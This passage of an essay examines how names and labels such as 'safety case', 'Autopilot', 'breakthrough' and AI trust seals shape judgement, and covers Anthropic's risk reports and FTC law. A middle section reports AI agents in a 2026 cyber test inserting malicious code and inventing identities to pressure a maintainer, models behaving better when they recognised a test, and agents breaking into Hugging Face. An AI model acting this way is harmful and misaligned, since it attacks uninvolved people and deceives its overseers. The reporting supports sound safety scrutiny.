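The ministry adopted these drafting principles but rejected the new name. Its replies appear in MEAP's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, an audit of what the ministry had done by about 2012. The ministry said that "safety case" was widely used and well understood, that "name changes will add confusion", and that it could achieve the same purpose without a new name. It also declined Haddon-Cave's suggestion to rename its "Director General Change" the "Director General Stability".

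What happened after the ministry's decision is a rough test of its claim that it didn't need the new name, and the results are mixed. The auditors found that front-line staff were increasingly involved in safety cases. Ministry of Defence guidance now has a section on what to do if a safety case concludes that the system isn't safe enough, so a negative answer is at least possible. Other industries also took up the lessons under the old name. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, lists the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

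The term "safety case" was less well understood than the ministry had said. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the review, later wrote that people had used it "liberally, inconsistently and with a variety of prefixes". Its audits found that people poorly understood how to develop a robust safety case. The ministry had also accepted Haddon-Cave's definition, under which a safety case confirms that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. But the regulator's manual defines it as a compelling argument that a system "is safe" for a given use, which is close to the wording he wanted to avoid.

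Nobody tried the new name, so there is no comparison to show whether keeping the old one brought the old habits back. The ministry also set up a regulator, rewrote its regulations and retrained staff at about the same time, which would have made it hard to credit a new name with any improvement. The auditors didn't check in detail whether safety cases had become shorter or more consistent.

An example from food safety hints at what a different name might have done. Food businesses plan their hygiene with a system called "hazard analysis and critical control points", which is named after hazards much as a "risk case" would be named after risks. Pennington chaired the inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of *E. coli* in South Wales, in which 157 people, mostly schoolchildren, fell ill and one died. The butcher responsible had such a plan, in which he boasted of hygiene awards and claimed to cool meat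 faster than is physically possible. He left out the bought-in products whose mishandling caused the outbreak. Pennington thought Haddon-Cave's description of the Nimrod safety case fitted the butcher's plan perfectly.

One butcher's plan shows that people can write a document named after hazards while assuming there are none. A single case can't show that names make no difference on average.

### Leveson's case against safety cases

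Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the task of writing a safety case as well as the way people carry it out. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to make this argument tend to look for evidence that supports it. Similarly, AI models that Shahriar and colleagues asked to "verify" code flagged fewer faults than those asked to "identify" violations. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an email discussion among safety engineers, Leveson (2014) added that reviewers have the same confirmation bias as authors.

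Leveson would rather have regulators prescribe which analyses a company must do. In a later message, she wrote that following a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't choose what to tell the regulator. This seems too strong, because somebody following the process still has to decide what counts as a hazard, and a standard procedure can also mislead people, as the fraud questionnaires misled auditors. Another participant, who had taught logic for decades, replied in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that assessors read similar documents under both systems, so any bias should affect both.

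Leveson's practical objections are harder to answer. If each company can invent its own argument, the regulator needs experts who can judge all of them. By her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or roughly 58 installations per inspector. An inspector with that workload would probably have to accept any argument that sounded good.

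She also complained that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases reduce accidents, and noted that civil aviation has an excellent record without them. But in the same discussion she warned against crediting accident rates to a style of regulation, since Britain's good workplace safety record predates safety cases by a century, and this warning applies to her aviation example too.

Andrew Rae of the University of York suggested settling some of this by experiment. He asked, among other things, whether someone could "prime" a reviewer to believe that a system is probably safe, and how this would change the reviewer's work. Putting "safe" in a program's name is one possible way to prime a reviewer. The experiments on AI judges have since partly answered the question for machines, but not for engineers who review safety cases.

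### Looking for reasons to doubt

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a problem but think a good method can reduce it. Their main remedy is to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want safety case writers to look for defeaters vigorously and record how they dealt with each one. Hawkins requires engineers to look for challenges each time they split a claim into smaller ones, before going any further, so every claim is provisional at first. Some engineers also write a complete argument that the system is unsafe.

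Searching for defeaters, meaning anything that would make a safety claim false, would have helped with the Nimrod if anyone had done it honestly. An engineer who asked what would make the claim about fire-fighting equipment false could have inspected an aircraft to find out. But the Nimrod team already had the right hazard on its list and an adviser whose job was to challenge the team. A team that believes its aircraft is safe anyway can write "no defeaters found" as easily as the Nimrod team wrote "tolerable". The search works best if the person doing it has something to gain from finding a problem.

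The way engineers draw the argument could also add to the bias. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave warned that a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its author starts by writing in the top box that the system is safe. The software company BlackBerry QNX claims there is "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias.

In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Chris Hobbs (2015) ran an experiment on the narrower question of whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. An influence on structure wouldn't by itself establish bias. Two engineers could arrange the claims about an insulin pump differently and still both consider the batteries, while two who arranged them identically could both forget the batteries. Measuring bias would require a test with planted hazards.

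### Risk reports from an AI company

Anthropic calls its reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe "risk reports", a name close to the one the ministry rejected. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the risk that the company's models would act against people's interests without anyone telling them to. Anthropic published it with an internal review and an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

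A report with "risk" in its title can still be an argument for safety. Anthropic introduced its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 as one that "argues" that the model poses no significant risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own, so the report is in effect a safety case. The company's more general Risk Report of February 2026 had the more open aim of evaluating "the degree to which" its systems pose catastrophic risks. The difference in wording may not matter much, because authors often state their conclusion first even when they reached it last. But it shows that one company can use the same title for both kinds of document.

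Anthropic also publishes a *system card* with each new model, which describes the model and reports test results. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, covers cybersecurity skills, alignment and the model's welfare. A system card can report a bad result without fitting it into an argument that the model is safe, although the cards also contain overall judgements about risk.

The table shows how Anthropic has worded its overall judgement about misaligned models.

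| Document | Judgement of the risk |
|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Report on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | "very low but not negligible" |
| Report on Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| System card for Claude Fable 5.1, citing the August 2026 Risk Report | "low rather than very low" |

Anthropic's judgement has become less reassuring over time, so the company isn't just repeating that its models are safe. It attributed the latest change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. In the report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also disclosed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed significant risks with that model, but said the same standard of work wouldn't be good enough for more capable ones.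 BAE Systems, by contrast, did not disclose the hazards it had left open.

Readers can tell that "low" is worse than "very low", but not whether the risk has doubled or gone up a hundredfold. The Nimrod safety case, despite its faults, sometimes avoided this problem. The Nimrod's engineers called a fuel leak "improbable" and also gave a figure, one in a million flying hours. The figure was badly wrong, and anyone could show that by counting leaks. It is much harder to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, but a published range would at least give critics something to check.

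### What the risk reports leave out

Like ARIA, Anthropic states some of what its reports leave out. The Opus 4.6 report doesn't cover harm that people cause deliberately with the model's help, and the February report covers only a few kinds of catastrophe.

The August 2026 report shows how a list of categories can become outdated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, points out that cyberattacks aren't among the four threats in the company policy that governs these reports. The report therefore has no chapter on them and doesn't rate them, although rud.is judged that cyber incidents had led to more of the report's changes than anything else. Anthropic tests models' hacking skills and publishes the results in system cards, so someone who wants to know how dangerous a model is to computer networks would need to read the system card as well as the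 risk report.

Outside reviewers can catch omissions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines the argument about AI that does AI research in Anthropic's February report. The reviewers doubted its survey evidence because METR's earlier research had found that people's answers to similar surveys are hard to calibrate. They also pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before it automates research completely, which the argument had missed. The doubt about the survey undercuts the argument, in Hawkins's terms, while the missing possibility is closer to a hazard left off the list. Unlike QinetiQ, METR had read the report it was reviewing.

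### Two accounts of one test

Anthropic presents itself as a company devoted to safety, so it might have reasons to describe its models' failures gently. The company and the UK's AI Security Institute both wrote about the same events in a July 2026 test, which allows a small comparison.

From 25 to 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Some agents targeted real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that they tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute found such behaviour in 10 of 122 runs and counted 19 separate actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's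 GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm to anyone.

The institute's language was more restrained than that of Anthropic, the company with the safety brand, at least in the passages quoted here. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, described "sustained, unsanctioned activity" directed at real people. Dunton quotes the institute as calling the behaviours "novel and potentially deceptive". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

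The company also had an excuse to delay the bad news but apparently didn't use it. The August risk report covered events only up to 15 July, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), and the test began ten days later. Yet the test was the immediate cause of the report's emphasis on cyber incidents, according to rud.is.

The difference in tone may have other causes. The institute published its first account within about ten days of the test, while Anthropic had until October to decide what to call the behaviour. The institute was also describing an accident in its own test, which gave it a reason to be cautious. A company known for safety may benefit from sounding severe about its own models, because it markets itself partly on its candour. Constellation Research headlined its article on an earlier disclosure "Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies: Real worry or marketing?"

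Safety is less central to OpenAI's brand, but the company didn't play down its worst incident of that month either. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it called the break-in a "warning shot", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). That phrase presents the event mainly as a lesson for the future, while "dishonesty" is a judgement on what the model did. But a few words from two companies aren't enough to show whether a safety brand makes a developer's writing softer or harsher.

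Each account's explanation matters more than the adjectives it uses. Anthropic had earlier written about four other incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. A model that attacks what it believes is a dummy target is much less alarming than one that knowingly attacks a stranger.

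To check whether a similar explanation applied to the July test, the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which may be why they behaved better.

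## What the public concludes from the name, and when the law demands proof

Few people who use an AI product will read a risk report about it. They decide how much to rely on the product based on its name, perhaps a slogan or a seal, and their own experience.

### Drivers and "Autopilot"

The best-known evidence about AI product names comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In 2018 interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers and asked each one about two driver-assistance systems, chosen at random from five. They gave the name of each system but not the make of car or any description.

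Of the drivers who heard the name "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist), according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Six percent thought it would be fine to nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports that the figure for "Autopilot" was the highest for every risky behaviour in the survey, and that the other four names differed less from one another.

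All five systems needed constant supervision, so the drivers were responding to the names or to what they associated with them. "Autopilot" was already famous, and some drivers may have been remembering news stories about Tesla. ProPilot Assist also has "pilot" in its name, but its figure was no higher than 33%. Either the word "Assist" offset the effect of "pilot", or Tesla's fame caused much of Autopilot's result, and a survey of five real product names can't show which.

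Cadillac designed Super Cruise to let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while Tesla told Autopilot drivers to keep theirs on. Yet more of the surveyed drivers thought it was safe to let go with Autopilot than with Super Cruise.

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three such systems. Among Super Cruise users, 53% were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPilot Assist users. Super Cruise, whose name had seemed less misleading, had the most overconfident users. Months of hands-free driving probably influenced them more than the name did, though some may also have chosen a Cadillac because they wanted a car that drives itself.

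### "Breakthrough" drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can designate a drug a "breakthrough therapy" when preliminary evidence suggests that it may be much better than existing treatments. This is an unusually clear example of an advance label, because the important trials may still be running when the FDA awards it.

*A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), by Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues, tested how the public understands the word "breakthrough". Healthy adults read a description of a cancer drug. According to The Rheumatologist, one group read only facts about the size of the trial, the side effects, and the drug's benefit, which was that tumours shrank in about half of the patients and the effect lasted seven months. Other groups read the same facts with the word "promising" or "breakthrough" added. The last two groups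 read "breakthrough" and were also told that the drug's continued approval might depend, or did depend, on further trials.

Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public* reports that 31% of people who read "breakthrough" without an explanation wrongly believed that the drug was proven to save lives, compared with 10% to 16% of those who read an explanation. A sentence or two removed between about half and two thirds of the error, which is better than the vague "All Other Problems" branch did for the students with the car that wouldn't start. Unlike that branch, the explanation specified what was still unknown.

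Participants also chose between two descriptions of a drug for a life-threatening condition, and more than 90% chose the one that included the word "breakthrough". That choice is reasonable if a patient has nothing else to go on, because even a slightly informative word should then decide it. A better test would make the "breakthrough" drug slightly worse on the facts and measure how many people still chose it.

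Krishnamurti thought simple disclosures could prevent some of the misunderstanding. Joseph Ross and Rita Redberg, whose editorial Reuters (2015) quotes, wanted Congress and the FDA to stop using such words altogether. The results partly support Krishnamurti. The explanations helped a lot, but at least one reader in ten still held a false belief about a cancer drug.

Offord's *Questions Raised About "Breakthrough" Therapies' Clinical Support* describes a 2018 study which found that breakthrough drugs won approval on weaker trial evidence than other drugs, roughly as one would expect of a scheme for approving drugs early. A patient who takes "breakthrough" to mean "proven" has drawn nearly the opposite of the right conclusion, even if the drug later turns out to be excellent.

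Doctors can misunderstand the designation too. *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards* (Deak, 2016) reports that a national survey of American specialists and internists found major gaps in what they knew about it and about the FDA's standards for approval. Of the 1,148 physicians contacted, 692 replied. A hospital that leaves the choice of an AI product to its experts may therefore still have to explain the label to them.

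### Telling people that a chatbot cares

Names and slogans often suggest something about a product's intentions. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that told people outright about a chatbot's motives. Each of the 310 participants talked to a chatbot for mental health support for about half an hour. According to Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, another that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and half to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s.

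The chatbots were the same for every group, so the descriptions were false or meaningless. But 88% of the people told that the chatbot cared believed it, and they rated its advice more highly. In the neutral group, 79% believed the description. Only 44% of those told it was manipulative believed that.

Liu and Gao found a similar pattern when AI models audited code: the models disputed false alarms much more often than false assurances. But people in the chatbot study had some reason to treat the two claims differently. Half an hour of nothing but bland sympathy gives someone who expects lies evidence against the warning, but it gives no evidence against the claim that a chatbot cares.

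People who thought the chatbot was caring also wrote to it more positively, it replied more positively, and the difference grew as the conversation went on. A favourable description can therefore change the evidence as well as the reader's judgement of it. A pharmacist testing "CareBot" might be polite to it because of its name and get careful answers, while a rude customer would get careless ones. The test's organisers would have to hide the name from the pharmacist as well as from the people who grade the transcripts, because the name can change what the transcripts contain.

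A sentence about motives is a much stronger hint than a name, so these figures probably overstate the effect of a name. But the descriptions had larger effects with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, and people now talk to chatbots far more capable than GPT-3.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a larger experiment on unfavourable labels, in which 2,610 people interacted with a sycophantic AI, one that tells users what they want to hear. Some saw no label, some saw a basic notice that it was an AI, and others saw a warning that it was sycophantic or a warning about how such an AI can affect users. The basic notice had no detectable effect. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the AI and their wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. At the top of that range, the average person who saw a warning trusted the AI about as much as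 someone at the 43rd percentile of those who didn't.

Most of these changes were smaller than 0.15, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful change, and the warnings had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people. A person can think less of an adviser and still follow the advice. If favourable labels work the same way, surveys that measure only trust will overstate the labels' effect on behaviour.

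### Seals of approval for AI

A certification label should be better than a name, because an outside body is supposed to have checked something before awarding it. People generally say they like the idea. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (2023). They concluded that such labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively, especially to people worried about their data.

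Experiments have given less consistent results. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues preregistered their study, *In seal we trust?* (2024), by publishing their plan before collecting data. They found that seals on AI systems generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted seals for verified systems more than any other kind, but understood them least.

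Wischnewski then joined a different team to study verification in financial advice. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited some money and could let an adviser invest it. The adviser was a certified human, an AI program with no credentials, a program that an agency had certified as unbiased, or a program with a mathematical proof that it would take their preferences into account. Trust hardly differed among the three programs, although the team had expected it to be higher for the certified program than for the one without credentials, and highest for the one with the proof. People entrusted a somewhat larger typical sum to the verified program, but the differences were not reliable. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed changed people's opinions far more than certification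 or proof did.

Ignoring the proof was arguably sensible, since it guaranteed that a cautious customer would get a low-risk portfolio, not that the portfolio would make money. A customer who ignored it may not have understood mathematical proof, or may have understood that this one did not cover returns.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. In three experiments, 128, 232 and 846 people read about imaginary systems such as MyJob, which decides whether to invite applicants for interview. A "Trustworthy AI" label made people trust the system more and say they were more likely to use it. In the second experiment, a label that also listed the EU group's seven requirements worked better than a plain one. In the third, which had the broadest sample, chosen to match the British population, the label raised ratings of the system's competence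 from 4.27 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale.

Three features of the third experiment may have strengthened the label's effect. Participants read that a panel of experts had checked the system against European criteria, which gave them an issuer to trust, and Wischnewski and colleagues had found that this matters. The comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", which sounds worse than not mentioning certification at all. MyJob doesn't exist, so participants had no experience of it to weigh against the label.

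The label also made an unlabelled competitor seem less competent. People who had rated a labelled system gave the competitor a competence score of 3.92, while people who hadn't seen the label gave it 4.21. So a label might lower trust in a good product whose maker didn't apply for one.

Replacing one favourable word with another has a much smaller effect. Dorsch and Deroy found that people rated automotive AI as more benevolent when it was described as "trustworthy" rather than "reliable". They had predicted the opposite, which is another reason to wait for a replication before giving the result much weight.

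### Whether the trust is deserved

Most of these experiments could not test whether people trusted the AI too much. MyJob, for example, made no decisions, so participants' trust could not be compared with how well it performed. Whether more trust is an improvement depends on whether people were too suspicious or too trusting to begin with.

Suppose an AI that examines skin lesions is right 80% of the time. People who see no label expect it to be right 65% of the time, and people who see one expect 90%. The label raises expectations by 25 points and reduces their error from 15 points to 10. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the same label increases the error from 5 points to 30. People would answer a questionnaire about trust the same way in both cases.

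Measuring calibration therefore requires an AI whose answers somebody can check. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used such an AI, a skin lesion classifier, with 418 people in the UK who worked through 15 cases. The design separates what people expect beforehand from how well the AI then performs on the cases they see.

*Certified But Imperfect* reports another experiment, which combined this with certification. The main figures come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services. The 644 participants used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, those with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). These differences faded after use, and the AI's reliability mattered most. People were more disappointed when a certified system performed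 badly than when an uncertified one did, and this lowered their trust.

According to the same summary, certification helped people rely on the AI appropriately, particularly when it was unreliable. But the measure was how often people followed correct advice, so someone who followed all of the AI's advice would get a perfect score. To know whether certification improved people's judgement, one would also need to know how often they rejected wrong advice.

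The study suggests that a label matters most before people have used a product, and for products whose failures they can't see. A driver finds out within a week that a car drifts out of its lane, but the user of a medical chatbot may never find out that it got a dose wrong. The public can't learn from experience whether a "safe" frontier model would help somebody build a weapon.

### When a label carries information

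Whether people should believe a label depends on who adopts it. Suppose there are 100 AI programs, 60 sound and 40 unsound, and any developer may call its program "trusted". Developers use the label for half of the sound programs and three quarters of the unsound ones.

| | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls itself "trusted" | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Doesn't | 30 | 10 | 75% |
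| All programs | 60 | 40 | 60% |

In this case, the label "trusted" is evidence that a program is not sound. A buyer who picks a program at random has a 60% chance of getting a sound one, compared with 50% if she picks a "trusted" program and 75% if she picks one without the label.

The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds that a labelled program is sound = odds for all programs × (share of sound programs with the label ÷ share of unsound programs with the label)

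In the example, the odds for all programs are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The second term is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or two thirds. Multiplying them gives 1, or even odds. If sound and unsound programs adopted the label equally often, the second term would be 1 and a buyer would learn nothing from the label, however many programs used it.

Companies with unsound AI programs might be more likely to call them "safe" because they need the word more. Any company can use the word, but one with a ten-year record can point to that instead. The opposite is also possible, since people who care about safety may be more likely to put it in the name. Nobody has counted how many sound and unsound AI programs have such names, so the shares in the example are only an illustration.

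A test changes the result by making the label harder for unsound programs to get. Suppose 60 sound and 40 unsound programs apply for a certificate, and the test passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Then 54 sound and 8 unsound programs get it, so a certified program has an 87% chance of being sound. The participants who trusted MyJob more because experts had checked it were reasoning correctly, given what they had read. If they did the same with a label that companies award themselves, and marked down the programs without it, they could easily end up trusting the less sound programs more.

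### A seal that the worse websites were more likely to carry

The economist Benjamin Edelman found a real case of this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first presented in 2006. He studied the privacy seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known organisation that certified websites. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated tests on websites, such as giving them new email addresses to see how much spam arrived and checking their downloads for unwanted software.

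By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. In terms of the formula, untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely to carry the seal as trustworthy ones. Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, in which a certificate that is easy to get attracts those with the most to hide. A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which did more checking, didn't show the same pattern.

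The comparison has limits. About 95% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were fine, so a shopper who trusted it would usually have come to no harm. The seal also covered privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor checked for spam and bad software. A site could say in its policy that it would share customers' addresses, do so, and deserve both the seal and the bad rating. Benchmarks have the same problem with construct validity.

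The two groups of sites also differed in ways other than honesty. A page about somebody's garden collects no addresses and offers no downloads, so it can't fail either test, and its owner has no reason to buy a seal. Edelman accounted for this by comparing only complex commercial sites, and the difference in honesty remained. But he couldn't assign seals at random, so his study shows which sites had them, not whether a seal made a site better or worse.

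*Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment with 757 people, found that those who were more sceptical of a web seal trusted the company displaying it less and felt less protected. A seal can therefore reduce trust in a company, even if the company earned the seal honestly.

TRUSTe told the public that it checked certified companies every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case and agreed to pay $200,000.

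### Evidence before the advertisement

American advertising law can give a company a strong reason to test a claim it has already decided to make. The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Under its *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984), a company that advertises "tests prove it" must have those tests. If an advertisement mentions no particular evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim, the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would want.

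A company can break the rule with a claim that later turns out to be true, if it had no evidence when it made the claim. This includes objective claims that a seller makes to customers through a label adopted before the evidence exists.

The FTC has applied the rule to AI in several recent cases, including these three, all of which the companies settled.

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged |
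|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (2024) | Its chatbot was a "robot lawyer" that could stand in for a human one | The company hadn't tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a lawyer |
| IntelliVision (2024) | Its face recognition software had no racial or gender bias | The company lacked evidence, and had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised |
| Workado (2025) | Its software detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | On general text, an independent test found 53% accuracy |

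DoNotPay's case bears most directly on naming. The FTC read "robot lawyer" alongside the company's other promises and treated it as a claim about how well the product worked, even though the phrase sounds like a joke or a nickname. McDermott's programmer risked only mockery by calling his loop UNDERSTAND, but a company that sells the loop to the public under that name may have to show that the loop understands something.

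A settlement usually restricts what the company may say next. IntelliVision, for example, may claim that its software is accurate or unbiased only if it has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. It can avoid the cost of testing by not making the claim, so the law leads to testing only when the claim is worth more to the company than the tests cost.

Some claims are easy to test. Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to advertise that its chatbot gives the right dose at least 99% of the time. If the true figure were only 99%, the chance of it answering 299 randomly chosen questions correctly in a row would be 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 5%. So about 300 questions without a mistake would support the claim at the usual standard of evidence. A pharmacist could check that many answers in a few days. The questions would have to resemble the ones customers ask, which is where a company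 might be tempted to cheat, and where Workado went wrong. The FTC alleged that Workado's model had learned mainly from academic writing, although the company sold it for text of all kinds.

### California and Tesla

The longest legal fight over an AI product's name ended without anyone having to test a car. In July 2022, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and the accompanying descriptions. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and pointed to its warnings that drivers must pay attention.

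In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing and avoid a sales suspension. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla had already begun calling the other package Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

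The dispute was about whether a buyer would misunderstand the words, which can be tested with a survey but not a road test. An IIHS survey had already found that nearly half of drivers thought they could let go of the wheel with a system called Autopilot, and this is more or less what a regulator needs to know about the name. Because the complaint was about wording, Tesla could comply by changing the words, which was much easier than building cars that needed no supervision.

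This took three and a half years, and Tesla kept selling cars under the disputed names during that time. The explanations in the drug study suggest that adding "Supervised" should help, but the word conflicts with "full self-driving", and a buyer may remember only "full self-driving".

### Claims that nobody can test

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) allows advertisers to use puffery, which is exaggeration so obvious that nobody will take it literally, such as "best coffee in the world." One way to tell a claim from puffery is to ask what would show it to be false.

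| What the pharmacy chain might say about its chatbot | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| "Gives the right dose 99% of the time" | A fair sample with clearly more than 1% wrong answers |
| "Treats men and women equally well" | More mistakes for one sex on otherwise identical questions |
| "Checked by pharmacists every week" | Records of weeks without a check |
| "A chatbot you can trust" | Nothing in particular |

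A cautious lawyer would choose the last line, though it tells customers the least. A rule that punishes false precision can therefore reward vagueness. The company that says "98% accurate" gets a letter from the FTC, while a competitor that has tested nothing and says "trusted by professionals like you" may not.

The FTC can partly correct for this because it considers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states. A claim can be deceptive even if most people aren't fooled, so long as it misleads a significant minority of reasonable customers. The name "Autopilot" doesn't explicitly promise that drivers can take their hands off the wheel, but a survey found that many drivers thought they could. Researchers could run similar surveys on "safe" and "trusted". If a third of customers thought "a chatbot you can trust" meant that a doctor had approved its answers, the phrase would no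 longer pass as harmless praise, and the chain would need a doctor to have approved them.

This law doesn't cover many of the most important names in AI research, because nobody sells anything under them. ARIA can call a program Safeguarded AI, and a university can publish a benchmark with "trust" in its title, without having to give the FTC any evidence. Critics who accuse such projects of safetywashing or ethics washing can only argue against them or try to embarrass them. The law does apply to companies that sell access to their models.

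### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

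A subpoena is a demand for information, and the FTC has not accused either company of deceiving anyone. It has no AI safety law to enforce, so it is using its ordinary power over unfair and deceptive practices. To prove deception, it would need specific statements that customers would have taken seriously. "We care about safety" would be hard to prove false, but a claim that a model can't reach the open internet during a test, or that it refuses a certain kind of request, is much easier to check against a company's internal records.

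The inquiry could lead to more testing, as the cases against smaller companies did. Anthropic expects that it may bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models. It could also make companies more guarded. In its risk reports, Anthropic admits to errors in training, monitoring and security, and a lawyer might now ask why it should publish its mistakes for a regulator to read. But silence is also risky, because under the FTC's policy a company can deceive customers by leaving out something important. A company that calls its model safe and knows of a serious failure is legally better off disclosing it than keeping quiet.
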